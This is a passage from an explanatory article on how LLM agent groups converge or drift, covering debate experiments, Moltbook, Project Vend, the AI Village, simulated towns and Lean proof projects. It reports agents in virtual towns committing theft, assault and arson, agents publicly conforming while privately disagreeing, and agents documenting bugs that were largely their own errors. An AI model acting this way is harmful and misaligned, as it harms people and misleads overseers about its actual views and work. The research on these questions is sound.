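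*E* = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ − Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *s*ᵢ.

The factor ½ is there because the double sum counts each pair twice. Pressure is low when friendly agents agree, unfriendly agents disagree and everyone follows their own leaning. Agents tend to move toward lower pressure, but with some randomness:

P(*s*ᵢ = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*ᵢ)), where *f*ᵢ = β Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ + *g*ᵢ.

Suppose β = 1 and an agent leans slightly toward no, with *g* = −0.5. Without neighbors, it says yes 38 percent of the time. If it has three friendly neighbors, two of whom say yes and one no, they contribute 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An unfriendly neighbor who says no also contributes 1, because disagreeing with it means saying yes. Adding *g* gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent now says yes 82 percent of the time.

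This version predicted some models' votes little better than chance, because it assumes that an unfriendly tie moves an agent away from its neighbor's opinion as strongly as a friendly tie moves it closer. El and colleagues therefore estimated separate weights for friendly and unfriendly ties. A positive weight in the table means an agent moves toward its neighbor's opinion.

| Model | Friendly, mathematics | Unfriendly, mathematics | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
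|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

Only GPT-4o mini, in political discussions, clearly moved away from neighbors it was supposed to disagree with. In most other cases, agents moved slightly toward such neighbors. Assigning some agents to be opponents may therefore do little to keep a succession debate divided.

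The weights also help explain why conviction rose over the rounds with all four models and both kinds of question. Conviction is the average of the squared opinions. It is 1 when each agent casts all five of its votes the same way, even if half the agents vote for and half against, and 0.04 when every agent's votes split three to two. An agent whose neighbors agree with it becomes more likely to keep its position, which makes the neighbors more likely to keep theirs. If this effect is strong compared with the randomness in the agents' votes, a community can't stay undecided.

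To test this, El and colleagues varied the randomness in the fitted equation and found the level at which communities switch between undecided and committed. The real agents' randomness was below that level in every case. The equation therefore accounts for the rise, but this result isn't independent evidence because they fitted the equation to the same kind of votes. They had also picked questions on which the models' answers were unstable, so conviction could rise a lot. An agent with higher conviction votes more consistently, but it doesn't necessarily have better reasons.

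### Mathematics and politics compared

On mathematics problems, communities of all four models moved from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. On political statements, communities of three of the four models moved from left to right more often than the reverse. The political figures cover 12 statements, balanced so that agreeing was the left-wing answer to half of them. The table gives percentages of communities.

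| Model | Leaned right at first | Leaned right after eight rounds | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 37 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75 | 96 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52 | 67 | 33 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | slightly below 53 | 13 | 15 |

With so few statements, each makes up about 8 percent of a model's communities, so a single statement could account for GPT-4o mini's shift, but Gemma's shift is too large for that. GPT-4o mini's communities started well to the left and still moved right, so the agents were not simply returning to where they began. El and colleagues suggest that discussion amplified biases in the underlying models.

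In both kinds of discussion, agents started out unsure, exchanged reasons, grew more certain and mostly converged. An observer could not tell the two apart from the votes alone, and would need the answer key to see that the mathematics groups had improved.

The mathematics result looks better than those of many earlier debate experiments, in which discussion lowered accuracy. One reason is that El and colleagues told the agents to give a gut answer without working through the problem, and used problems on which such answers were unstable. Many groups therefore started out wrong on problems that at least some agents could solve. By writing and reading two-sentence reasons, the agents may have done some of the thinking that the instructions had ruled out. A single agent allowed to work through the problem might have gained as much, but the experiment did not test this.

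Some evidence suggests that the agents responded to quality. With all four models, a friendly neighbor had more influence when its answer was right than when it was wrong. For GPT-4o mini, the extra weight was 2.29 for right answers and 1.98 for wrong ones. Right answers may have come with better reasons, or agents may have been quicker to accept an answer they were already close to finding. El and colleagues' equation doesn't include the content of the messages, so it can't be used to distinguish these explanations or to determine whether political arguments persuaded agents because they were good.

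Some movement had nothing to do with an answer's content. Llama's communities drifted toward one of the two answer labels regardless of which answer it stood for, and the share favoring the other label fell from 39 to 16 percent.

### Identical communities, different endings

El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same personas, question and ties, so that only random sampling differed. The four runs often ended differently. One might keep its opening majority while another lost it or switched sides. The equation predicted the overall mix of outcomes with an error of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics, but it was less accurate for particular communities. The verdict of a succession debate run only once could therefore be due to chance, even if the model has a strong leaning on average.

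Who talks to whom can also decide the result, though clear cases were uncommon. On one question, communities with randomly drawn ties kept their initial majority in all four runs, while communities arranged in a square grid of friendly ties switched sides in all four.

In another test, El and colleagues combined 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with 32 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both newer than the four models in the main experiment. They scored the equation's predictions so that always predicting "no change" would earn 50 percent. The equation scored 82 percent on the next vote in political discussions and 80 percent in mathematics. When used to predict all eight rounds from the opening votes, it scored 70 and 67 percent. The test used one network and one run per question. The results show that newer models still influence one another in a fairly regular way, but El and colleagues did not report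 whether these agents became more accurate at mathematics or moved to the right on politics.

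## What happens in agent communities left running for days or weeks

Some groups of agents have run for days or months, on a social network, in a shop or in a simulated town. Observing them can show that a kind of drift occurs outside controlled experiments, and a single group that doesn't drift can refute the claim that long-running agents always do. But these observations seldom reveal what causes drift, because the systems differ in their models, tasks, tools and amount of human help all at once.

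### Influence and variety on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote in topical forums. It opened in early 2026 and soon had more than two million registered agents. People connect their own agents to it, so the agents' models and instructions vary. If conversation among agents always led to homogenization, the posts should have become more alike over time.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that posts on a social site for AI agents did not keep growing more alike. Their similarity to their ten nearest neighbors in embedding space rose for about three days after the site took off, then leveled off. Agents kept introducing new phrases and abandoning old ones. The average embedding of all posts hardly changed from one day to the next, with a cosine similarity close to 1 (the maximum), even though two posts picked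 at random had little in common.

These results are compatible because differences between individual posts cancel out in an average. Suppose agents write 10,000 posts a day and the average similarity between two posts is only 0.1. If the mix of subjects stays the same, the averages for any two days will still have a similarity of about 0.999. The stable average therefore means that the mix of subjects changed little, not that the agents came to agree.

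The agents also seemed to have little influence on one another. Li and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, looking only at agents with at least ten posts. Most agents changed only modestly, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average as toward it. After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20. Agents did not move toward the subjects of their own most popular posts either. Some agents attracted a lot of attention on a given day, but others soon took their place.

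*MoltNet* (2026), an analysis of 148,000 Moltbook agents over one month, reports more influence among agents. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from their stated personas. They adopted the customs of particular forums and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread made later replies more hostile.

Both analyses could be right about influence, since an agent can adopt a forum's way of replying without changing the subjects of its own posts. Their findings on personas are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues found that the most active agents changed least, while *MoltNet* reports that agents departed further from their personas the more they interacted. Chance may partly explain the first result, because an average of a few posts fluctuates more than an average of hundreds, making less active agents appear to change more.

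It is also unclear how much of this behavior came from the agents. Li and colleagues say that no human users take part, but an agent may publish what its owner told it to write, and an analysis of the posts can't detect this. They suggest that an agent's course depends mostly on its model or initial prompt. If so, much of Moltbook's variety may come from the many people who wrote the prompts. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that a closed debate would stay varied. A Moltbook agent also reads only a small part of a huge site, whereas the twelve agents in a succession debate would all read the same growing transcript.

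### A shop and a village

In Project Vend, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which lasted several months and used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a boss, Seymour Cash, another agent on the same model. Cash set sales targets, and the two discussed strategy in their own chat channel.

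Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents, Claudius and Cash, had chatted all night and moved on to "eternal transcendence". In one published exchange, Cash celebrated an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius replied with a longer celebration of it. Anthropic compares these chats to the spiritual bliss in its tests of two Claude copies with no set task. Unlike those copies, Claudius and Cash had a task, and their celebration still included it, listing sales of $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents.

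Despite the drift at night, weeks with a loss became rare over the second phase, and Claudius got better at finding products and setting prices. Presumably few customers wrote at night, so the agents mostly responded to each other. This would fit the idea that a closed loop encourages drift, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the agents drifted at night or whether they also drifted on busy days. More aggressive prompting eventually stopped the spiritual talk.

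Cash, Claudius's boss, was supposed to make it stricter with customers, and discounts did fall by about 80 percent. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic attributes the failure partly to both agents running on the same model, which gave Cash many of Claudius's blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead before a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another agent, which had the separate job of designing merchandise, was more useful than Cash.

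The AI Village is a longer experiment with more varied models. According to its organizers' *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat, and staff set a new open-ended goal every one to four weeks. In the first nine months, 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers pursued 16 goals, each for 20 to 80 hours. The Village began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it later grew to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

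These agents tended to become preoccupied with obstacles rather than spirituality. In December 2025, the staff let each agent choose its own goal for a week. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) recounts that the agents began writing elaborate documentation of supposed computer bugs, until an organizer told them most of the problems were their own mistakes. They then built more useful things, such as dashboards and a procedure for managing their memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days trying to receive a single file.

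An assigned goal did not reliably prevent this. When the goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, the agents spent most of the first 11 days on technical problems instead of making the game popular, according to a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AI Digest's timeline. They did send more than 120 marketing emails. In November 2025, they had to start blogs and take part in the wider blogosphere. *The best lack all conviction*, an account of one day in the Village, notes that they started the blogs but were less consistent about taking part in the blogosphere. They may have managed to start the blogs because that is a definite task with an obvious end.

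Access to outside information isn't enough to keep a group of agents from drifting. The agents could use the whole internet, but in December they still needed someone to tell them that they were wrong. An agent that has mistaken its own error for a bug can read any number of web pages without discovering the mistake.

### Five virtual towns

Emergence AI, a company in New York, tested how much the outcome depends on the model. It built five identical virtual towns and put ten agents in each for up to 15 days. Four towns had agents from a single model family (Claude, GPT, Grok or Gemini), and the fifth had a mixture of all four. Under the rules described in *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, agents had to earn a digital currency to pay for energy, and they died if they ran out. They had more than 120 tools, including some for theft and violence. They could propose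 laws and vote on them, but nothing enforced the laws.

| Town | How long it lasted | Survivors | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15 days | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 15 days | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 15 days | 3 | 352 |
| GPT | 7 days at most | 0 | 2 |
| Grok | 4 days | 0 | 183 |

The GPT agents drifted from their most urgent task, earning enough to live on, into discussing how to cooperate on it, and none of them succeeded. The Claude agents were peaceful but almost never disagreed. They made 58 proposals and cast 332 votes, 98 percent of them in favor. The proposals may have been sensible and uncontroversial, or the agents may have approved whatever another agent suggested, and the vote counts don't show which.

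The crime totals are misleading because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, counting all ten Grok agents for all four days. Yet every Gemini agent survived and every Grok agent died, so the crime rate can't explain the difference, though the kind of crime might. Grok agents committed more than a hundred assaults and six arsons, and burned down the police station. In the Gemini town, crime was still increasing when the experiment ended, so 15 days may have been too short to see how that town would turn out.

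The most informative case is the mixed town, where Claude agents, which had committed no crimes when living only with each other, committed theft and intimidation. Two Gemini agents there formed an alliance, gained power and burned down public institutions before falling out, and one of them cast the deciding vote for its own expulsion. A model's behavior among copies of itself may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior among other models.

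However, each condition had only one town. Ten agents living together influence one another, so each town is closer to one observation than to ten. El and colleagues found that even communities with identical agents, questions and ties often ended differently, so another Grok town might have survived. In *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (November 2026), Yetman contrasts models that created stable homes with models that burned everything down. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of that contrast is due to the models.

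The towns described in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* are weak evidence that agents would do the same in the real world. The designers gave the agents arson as a tool and enforced no penalty for using it, so the agents may have treated it as a permitted move in a game.

### Two mathematics projects that stayed on course

Other groups of agents have worked for just as long without drifting off task. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step, and it came to 13 million lines with about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

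Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports several failed attempts in which the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a shared graph of the statements they had to prove. An agent could split a difficult statement into smaller ones, and other agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Once agents had proved all the pieces, and Lean had accepted the proof that combined them, the platform marked the original statement as proved.

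People occasionally advised on priorities, such as finishing one theorem soon, but wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents checked one another's work, usually confirming that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's day-by-day account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, describes a lemma that one agent approved on the last day. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about, and the first agent reported its mistake before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

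One agent objected, gave a reason that others could check, and changed the group's course, which is close to what one would want from a deliberation. Claude selected most of the published excerpts, so they may show the agents at their best. But the evidence for the final proof doesn't depend on the agents' own account. After the project ended, the team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform, and two independent checking tools accepted the result.

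The agents' excitement at the end resembles the messages in Project Vend. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent wrote "WOW" and several called the moment historic. But the agent that wrote "WOW" also planned to verify the result before posting about it. Another told its readers that the platform had checked each statement separately, so they should call the theorem proved only "pending the independent re-check".

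Axiom Math, which builds AI for mathematics, ran an even longer project. Over 24 days, its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says the original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread across more than 500 articles. The agents' version has 43.1 million lines of Lean.

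The agents started from a blueprint of the proof, but parts of the published argument could not be formalized in Lean as written. Most of the problems were small, such as typographical errors, but in 34 places the agents' version had to depart from the literature more significantly. The biggest departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe finding a problem in one published argument and using a different route. A group that deferred to the literature would have repeated the argument, but Lean checks every step, including those that experts have published.

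### Goals, checks and shared records

Project length alone can't explain why some groups drift. The Fermat agents produced about six billion tokens, more than 1,000 times as much text as the twelve agents would write in 1,000 rounds of debate. However, each agent could work on one statement at a time and use the shared graph to find its next task, instead of following a single conversation. Claudius and Cash, by contrast, spent whole nights replying to each other. A long shared transcript could therefore still cause drift, as the semantic collapse in 1,000-round conversations suggests.

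Outside checks may explain the difference. Lean would have rejected a faulty proof even if another Fermat agent had praised it. Claudius and Cash could check their sales figures, but they had no outside check that would reject a message about eternal transcendence. The Village agents could file reports about imaginary bugs for days because no program tested whether the bugs existed.

A goal probably helps most when the agents can see how far they are from reaching it. Claudius had sales targets and the Village agents usually had assignments, but both drifted anyway. A goal like "make the game popular" doesn't specify a next step, and fixing one more bug always looks like progress. On Prove2Me, by contrast, the agents could see exactly which statements remained unproved.

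A fixed goal and a proof checker are not enough, though, even together. The Fermat agents had both during their failed attempts and still lost track of the project. The main change after that was the shared record of what they had proved and what was left. Of these cases, this is the best evidence for the effect of a single feature, although the platform also made checking faster and earlier results easier to find.

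Constant human direction was not essential. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, used about a third as many tokens as the first project and produced a proof one-seventh as long. One agent led the other 999, and they coordinated through a shared database. People had still done much of the steering in advance by supplying 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first project. The software also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining.

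A check also prevents only the faults it tests for. In the first Fermat proof, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. The agents restated one basic lemma in more than 300 files. Lean accepted the repetition because it doesn't make a proof wrong. The repetition came largely from proving each statement separately, not from agents copying one another in conversation, but it shows how much redundancy can accumulate in a project whose results are correct.

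These comparisons leave several other explanations open. The Fermat agents ran on a much newer model than Claudius did, and Anthropic's tests found no long spiritual endings in Claude 4.5 or later models when two copies talked freely. The kind of cooperation also differed, since a mathematics project can consist mostly of well-defined requests, whereas a debate about AI succession is a discussion among peers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with well-defined requests and results, but have more trouble treating one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

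Researchers could separate these causes by giving several groups of the same agents the same mathematics problems. One group would see Lean's verdicts as it worked, and another would see them only at the end. Other groups would work with and without a shared list of unproved statements. If only the agents working without the verdicts began to accept false lemmas or wander from the problem, the difference would be due to Lean's feedback and not to the model or the subject.

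## How to tell a reasoned conclusion from an attractor

Good reasoning also makes people converge. Twelve mathematicians who disagree about a conjecture will usually all accept a correct proof once they have checked it, and later discussions will keep reaching the same answer. Twelve agents in an attractor state can look much like those mathematicians from the outside. The agents' agreement supports their conclusion only to the extent that they would have been less likely to reach it if it were wrong.

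### What one verdict is worth

Suppose a debate about AI succession ends in a yes regardless of merit with probability *d*, and that the agents otherwise judge correctly 90 percent of the time. Then

P(yes | yes is right) = *d* + 0.9(1 − *d*) and P(yes | yes is wrong) = *d* + 0.1(1 − *d*).

The ratio of these probabilities shows how strongly a yes verdict supports yes being right. It is 9 to 1 at *d* = 0, about 1.7 to 1 (0.95 to 0.55) at *d* = 0.5, and about 1.2 to 1 (0.98 to 0.82) at *d* = 0.8. Someone who began by thinking yes and no equally likely should end up 90, 63 or 54 percent confident in the verdict, respectively.

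A no is equally strong evidence for any *d* below 1. The model says no with probability 0.9(1 − *d*) if no is right and 0.1(1 − *d*) if no is wrong, so the ratio is always 9 to 1. A no from a model that leans toward yes is therefore much better evidence than a yes.

You can't work out *d* by counting verdicts. We would expect 980 of 1,000 debates to end in a yes if yes is right and *d* is 0.8, but also if yes is wrong and *d* is about 0.98.

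### What a thousand verdicts are worth

Liu and colleagues' formula for correlated votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), applies to whole debates as well as to single agents. If *n* votes each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much. With ρ = 0.3, a thousand runs are worth

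1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

independent ones. Ten runs are already worth 2.7, so the other 990 add very little.

To estimate ρ, researchers need many questions with known answers, so that they can see whether different runs get the same ones wrong. They can't estimate it from the succession question alone. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and it may be too low, because errors are often more strongly correlated than that even between different models.

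### Errors and ideas that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes even across companies.

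Some of this overlap is harmless. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also choose them more often. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate logically, each of which 100 people had also answered. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Across three sets of questions, human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. The estimate for people assumes that their answers to a given question are independent.

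When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make them more independent, but raised the correlation between them to 0.46.

Using models from different companies is only a partial remedy. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still beat each of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

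The number of effective votes also depends on the measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two votes when measured only by right and wrong answers, but between 4.2 and 6.5 people when measured by how many different ways they departed from human opinion. In panels of five or seven of the most accurate models, replacing one or two members with less accurate models raised this diversity by 25 to 56 percent and slightly improved accuracy. Organizers of a mixed debate should therefore look for models that make different mistakes, not just models from different companies.

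Different models may also come up with the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Most answers to that request compared time to a river. For the 25 models they examined most closely, the average embedding similarity between different models' answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82.

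Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will be similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some homogeneity remains after this correction. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the river metaphor in 81 percent of 750 answers from newer models. But neither study asked people for metaphors, so we don't know whether people would be more original.

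### Six tests

Researchers can change the conditions of the debate to test whether a verdict rests on reasons or comes from an attractor. The table shows what to expect in each case.

| Test | If the agents reasoned | If they reached an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Have agents vote before the discussion, and again after thinking alone | Where discussion changes votes, new arguments explain the change | The verdict is there from the start, or forms without any exchange of reasons |
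| Reverse the starting positions and the speaking order | The verdict stays the same | The verdict stays the same if there is one strong attractor, and may change if there are several |
| Use different models | The verdict usually stays the same | The verdict changes with the model, unless the models share a leaning |
| Remove the decisive argument | Support for the verdict falls | The verdict stays the same and the agents find other reasons |
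| Plant questions with known answers | The agents find the right answer, whichever it is | The agents lean the same way, whichever answer is right |
| Compare private and public opinions | The two match | The two may differ if conformity holds the agreement together |

Changing the speaking order shouldn't affect the verdict, but a verdict that stays the same could come from good reasoning or from an attractor so strong that every debate ends there. To tell which, researchers have to change something that should affect the verdict, such as the arguments or the facts. If no change of either kind alters the verdict, it is probably an attractor.

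### Votes before and after discussion

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* gives the most thorough example of voting before discussion. Seven models from different companies judged whether pieces of code were correct, first without seeing one another's verdicts and then over three rounds of debate. On the 291 pieces for which every vote was readable, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent in one round. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent.

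At first, 24 of the panel's verdicts were wrong, and 16 of those had at least one dissenting vote, which an observer could have taken as a warning. After three rounds, 22 verdicts were wrong, and all 22 were unanimous.

The study tested what had produced the agreement by repeating the first round of debate with different information. The first vote was unanimous on 43.2 percent of the 280 pieces of code in the table.

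| What the judges received before voting again | Unanimous afterward (%) |
|---|---|
| Only a request to look again | 83.6 |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2 |
| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6 |
| The others' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9 |

Most of the agreement formed even when the judges learned nothing about one another's views. Adding reasons to the verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points. When judges changed their verdicts after seeing random ones, they moved toward the random majority about 90 percent of the time.

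The design probably understates what arguments can do. Judges saw at most 400 characters of reasons from each of the other judges, and more than half of the 600 pieces of code were dropped because of unreadable votes. The first vote had been split on most of the dropped pieces, where good arguments might have mattered most. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that another agent's reasoning had more influence than its answer alone. But agents interrupted right after reading the messages often already gave the answer they would later switch to, so the reasoning agents write after reading may often justify a change that has already happened.

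Without this kind of control, a researcher could attribute agreement to discussion when it would have formed anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) makes a similar comparison, separating the effects of reconsidering alone, seeing other agents' positions and reading their reasons.

### Private and public opinions

An agent's public statements can differ from its private answers. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes an agent deciding whether someone should get a promotion. After one turn, it switched from no to yes in the discussion, citing the support of the organization's leaders, but its off-the-record answer remained no. The other agent supported the promotion throughout, so an observer of the discussion would have counted two votes in favor.

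Disagreement can also persist inside the model, as the earlier comparison of stated and internal agreement suggested. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that had given in to the majority still represented their original premise in their activations, but cautions that a model can represent a premise without believing it.

In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), by contrast, agents often adopted a falsehood in their private answers but rarely endorsed it in public. A private ballot can therefore show that a consensus is weaker than it looks, or that a debate has changed the agents more than the transcript shows. If private and public votes match, the agents probably aren't just conforming in public, but they may still share an unexamined leaning.

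The tone of a discussion is a poor guide to whether its conclusion was reasoned or an attractor. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three agents, using models such as GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, discussed 50 political and social questions. Agents strongly agreed with each other in 71 to 96 percent of replies when instructed to be friendly, but in only 10 to 19 percent when instructed to be hostile. Yet an agent's last choice matched its first in more than 92 percent of comparisons, so the long exchanges added little to a vote before discussion.

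### Speaking order and small changes of wording

Earlier experiments on moral conflicts showed that speaking order can decide a verdict. *When Order Matters* (2026) isolates this effect by running each debate in mirrored orders with the same models, questions and procedure. But getting the same verdict in both orders is not enough to show that the agents reasoned their way to it. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* tried all six orders of three agents. Everyone's early attitudes were further right when the Republican agent spoke first and further left when the Democrat did, but by the closing remarks they were mostly the same whatever the order. The agents may have corrected for who spoke first, but a pull toward the model's own position would produce the same result.

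Rewording the question without changing its meaning tests for sensitivity to even smaller differences. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy problems for 20 rounds and choose among three options. They ran copies of Qwen2.5-7B on a single processor and always took the most probable token, so repeating a debate gave the same transcript. They wrote each problem in 20 ways, changing only phrasing or formatting. The committees' preferences often diverged over the rounds, and the final decision changed in many cases.

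Shimao and colleagues measured the average distance between the committees' preferences, *D*(*t*), and fitted the curve

*D*(*t*) ≈ *D*(3) × e^(λ(*t* − 3))

to rounds 3 to 20. A positive λ means that small differences grow. They also ran commercial models with identical prompts and the temperature at 0, which many users expect to give nearly identical results. For a health policy problem, λ was 0.022 for five copies of GPT-4.1 mini without assigned roles and 0.095 for a mixture of models without roles. At those rates, differences grow about 1.5-fold and fivefold over the 17 rounds. Assigning roles increased the divergence among identical agents but reduced it in the mixed committee. Letting agents read fewer of the earlier arguments reduced λ in all four problems on which the researchers tried it.

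The researchers call this sensitivity to starting conditions but don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense. The distance between preferences has an upper limit, so it can't grow exponentially forever. Some of the sensitivity existed without discussion, since agents judging alone sometimes changed their answers when the wording changed, but discussion usually increased it.

In a follow-up experiment, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*) slightly altered the model's activations while it was choosing a single token. Where the two most probable tokens were nearly tied, this changed the text that followed in 12 percent of 5,120 attempts. Where one token was clearly ahead, it changed the text in none of 2,560 attempts. The researchers then continued 15 of the altered debates to the end. All 15 continued with different wording,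 and three ended in a different decision. Because they chose which debates to continue, the result shows that one different word can change the decision, but not how often it will.

Such sensitivity is compatible with attractor states, since a small change of wording can decide which of two attractors a group reaches when it is near a tipping point. A careful group could also waver when the arguments are evenly balanced, so a sensitive verdict doesn't prove that the agents ignored them. In either case, a single debate provides little evidence about the merits, as the differing results of identical communities also showed.

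### Removing arguments and planting questions

If the agents say that one argument convinced them, researchers can rerun the debate without it. *ARGORA* (2026) runs a similar test on a map of the arguments in a discussion, looking for the single line of argument whose removal would make a different position win. This shows which argument matters in the map, but the agents might have reached the same verdict in a way the map doesn't capture, so a full test requires a new debate.

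Suppose the twelve agents say they approve succession because AI successors would be happier than people. Researchers could run the debate again and tell the agents to assume that successors would be exactly as happy as people. If the agents all still approve and now praise the successors' creativity, the argument about happiness probably wasn't decisive. But several arguments might each be enough on their own, so the researchers would have to remove the main arguments together as well as one at a time. They would also need to replace each removed argument with neutral text of the same length, in case shortening the discussion changes the result.

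Qian made a comparison of this kind within a debate. Qwen3.8-27B agreed less with its own earlier statement after reading another agent's argument against its position than after reading neutral text. In 46 of 55 cases, its most likely rating of that statement fell from complete agreement to mostly agreeing. The probability of its chosen answer hardly moved, so the arguments' effect was too small to change a vote.

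Researchers can measure how strongly a verdict counts as evidence by planting questions that resemble the real one but have known answers, half of them yes and half no. Suppose the agents say yes to 95 percent of the questions where yes is right and 55 percent of those where no is right. A yes from these agents then favors yes by 0.95 to 0.55, or about 1.7 to 1, and calculating this doesn't require knowing *d*. One planted question could describe AI successors that are certain to break down within ten years and leave nobody behind. If the agents approve of even those successors, they are not responding to the facts.

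Some planted questions should be ones that most agents get wrong at first, because easy questions would make almost any group look reliable. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu et al., 2025) tested agents on logic puzzles. Agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97 percent of the time with every model tested, and the models differed clearly only when the majority was wrong.

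Good results on planted questions may not carry over to the real one. In the communities that El and colleagues studied, discussion improved answers to mathematics problems, but political opinions mostly drifted to the right. Planted questions should therefore be as similar as possible to the real question about AI succession, though the more similar they are, the less certain anyone can be of their answers. Bad results are more informative, because agents that fail on clear cases are unlikely to do better on a harder one.

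### How human groups compare

People in groups also converge for poor reasons. *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how like-minded people tend to become more extreme as they talk. According to psychological research summarized in *Believed but Not Said*, majorities change what people say more than what they privately think. Simulated debates therefore shouldn't have to meet a standard that human groups don't meet.

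Polarization is easier to detect than a model's attractor. Human groups that start with opposite leanings tend to move further apart, and their disagreement shows that at least one has gone wrong. Groups of agents running on one model may instead converge on the same position from opposite starting points, which looks like confirmation.

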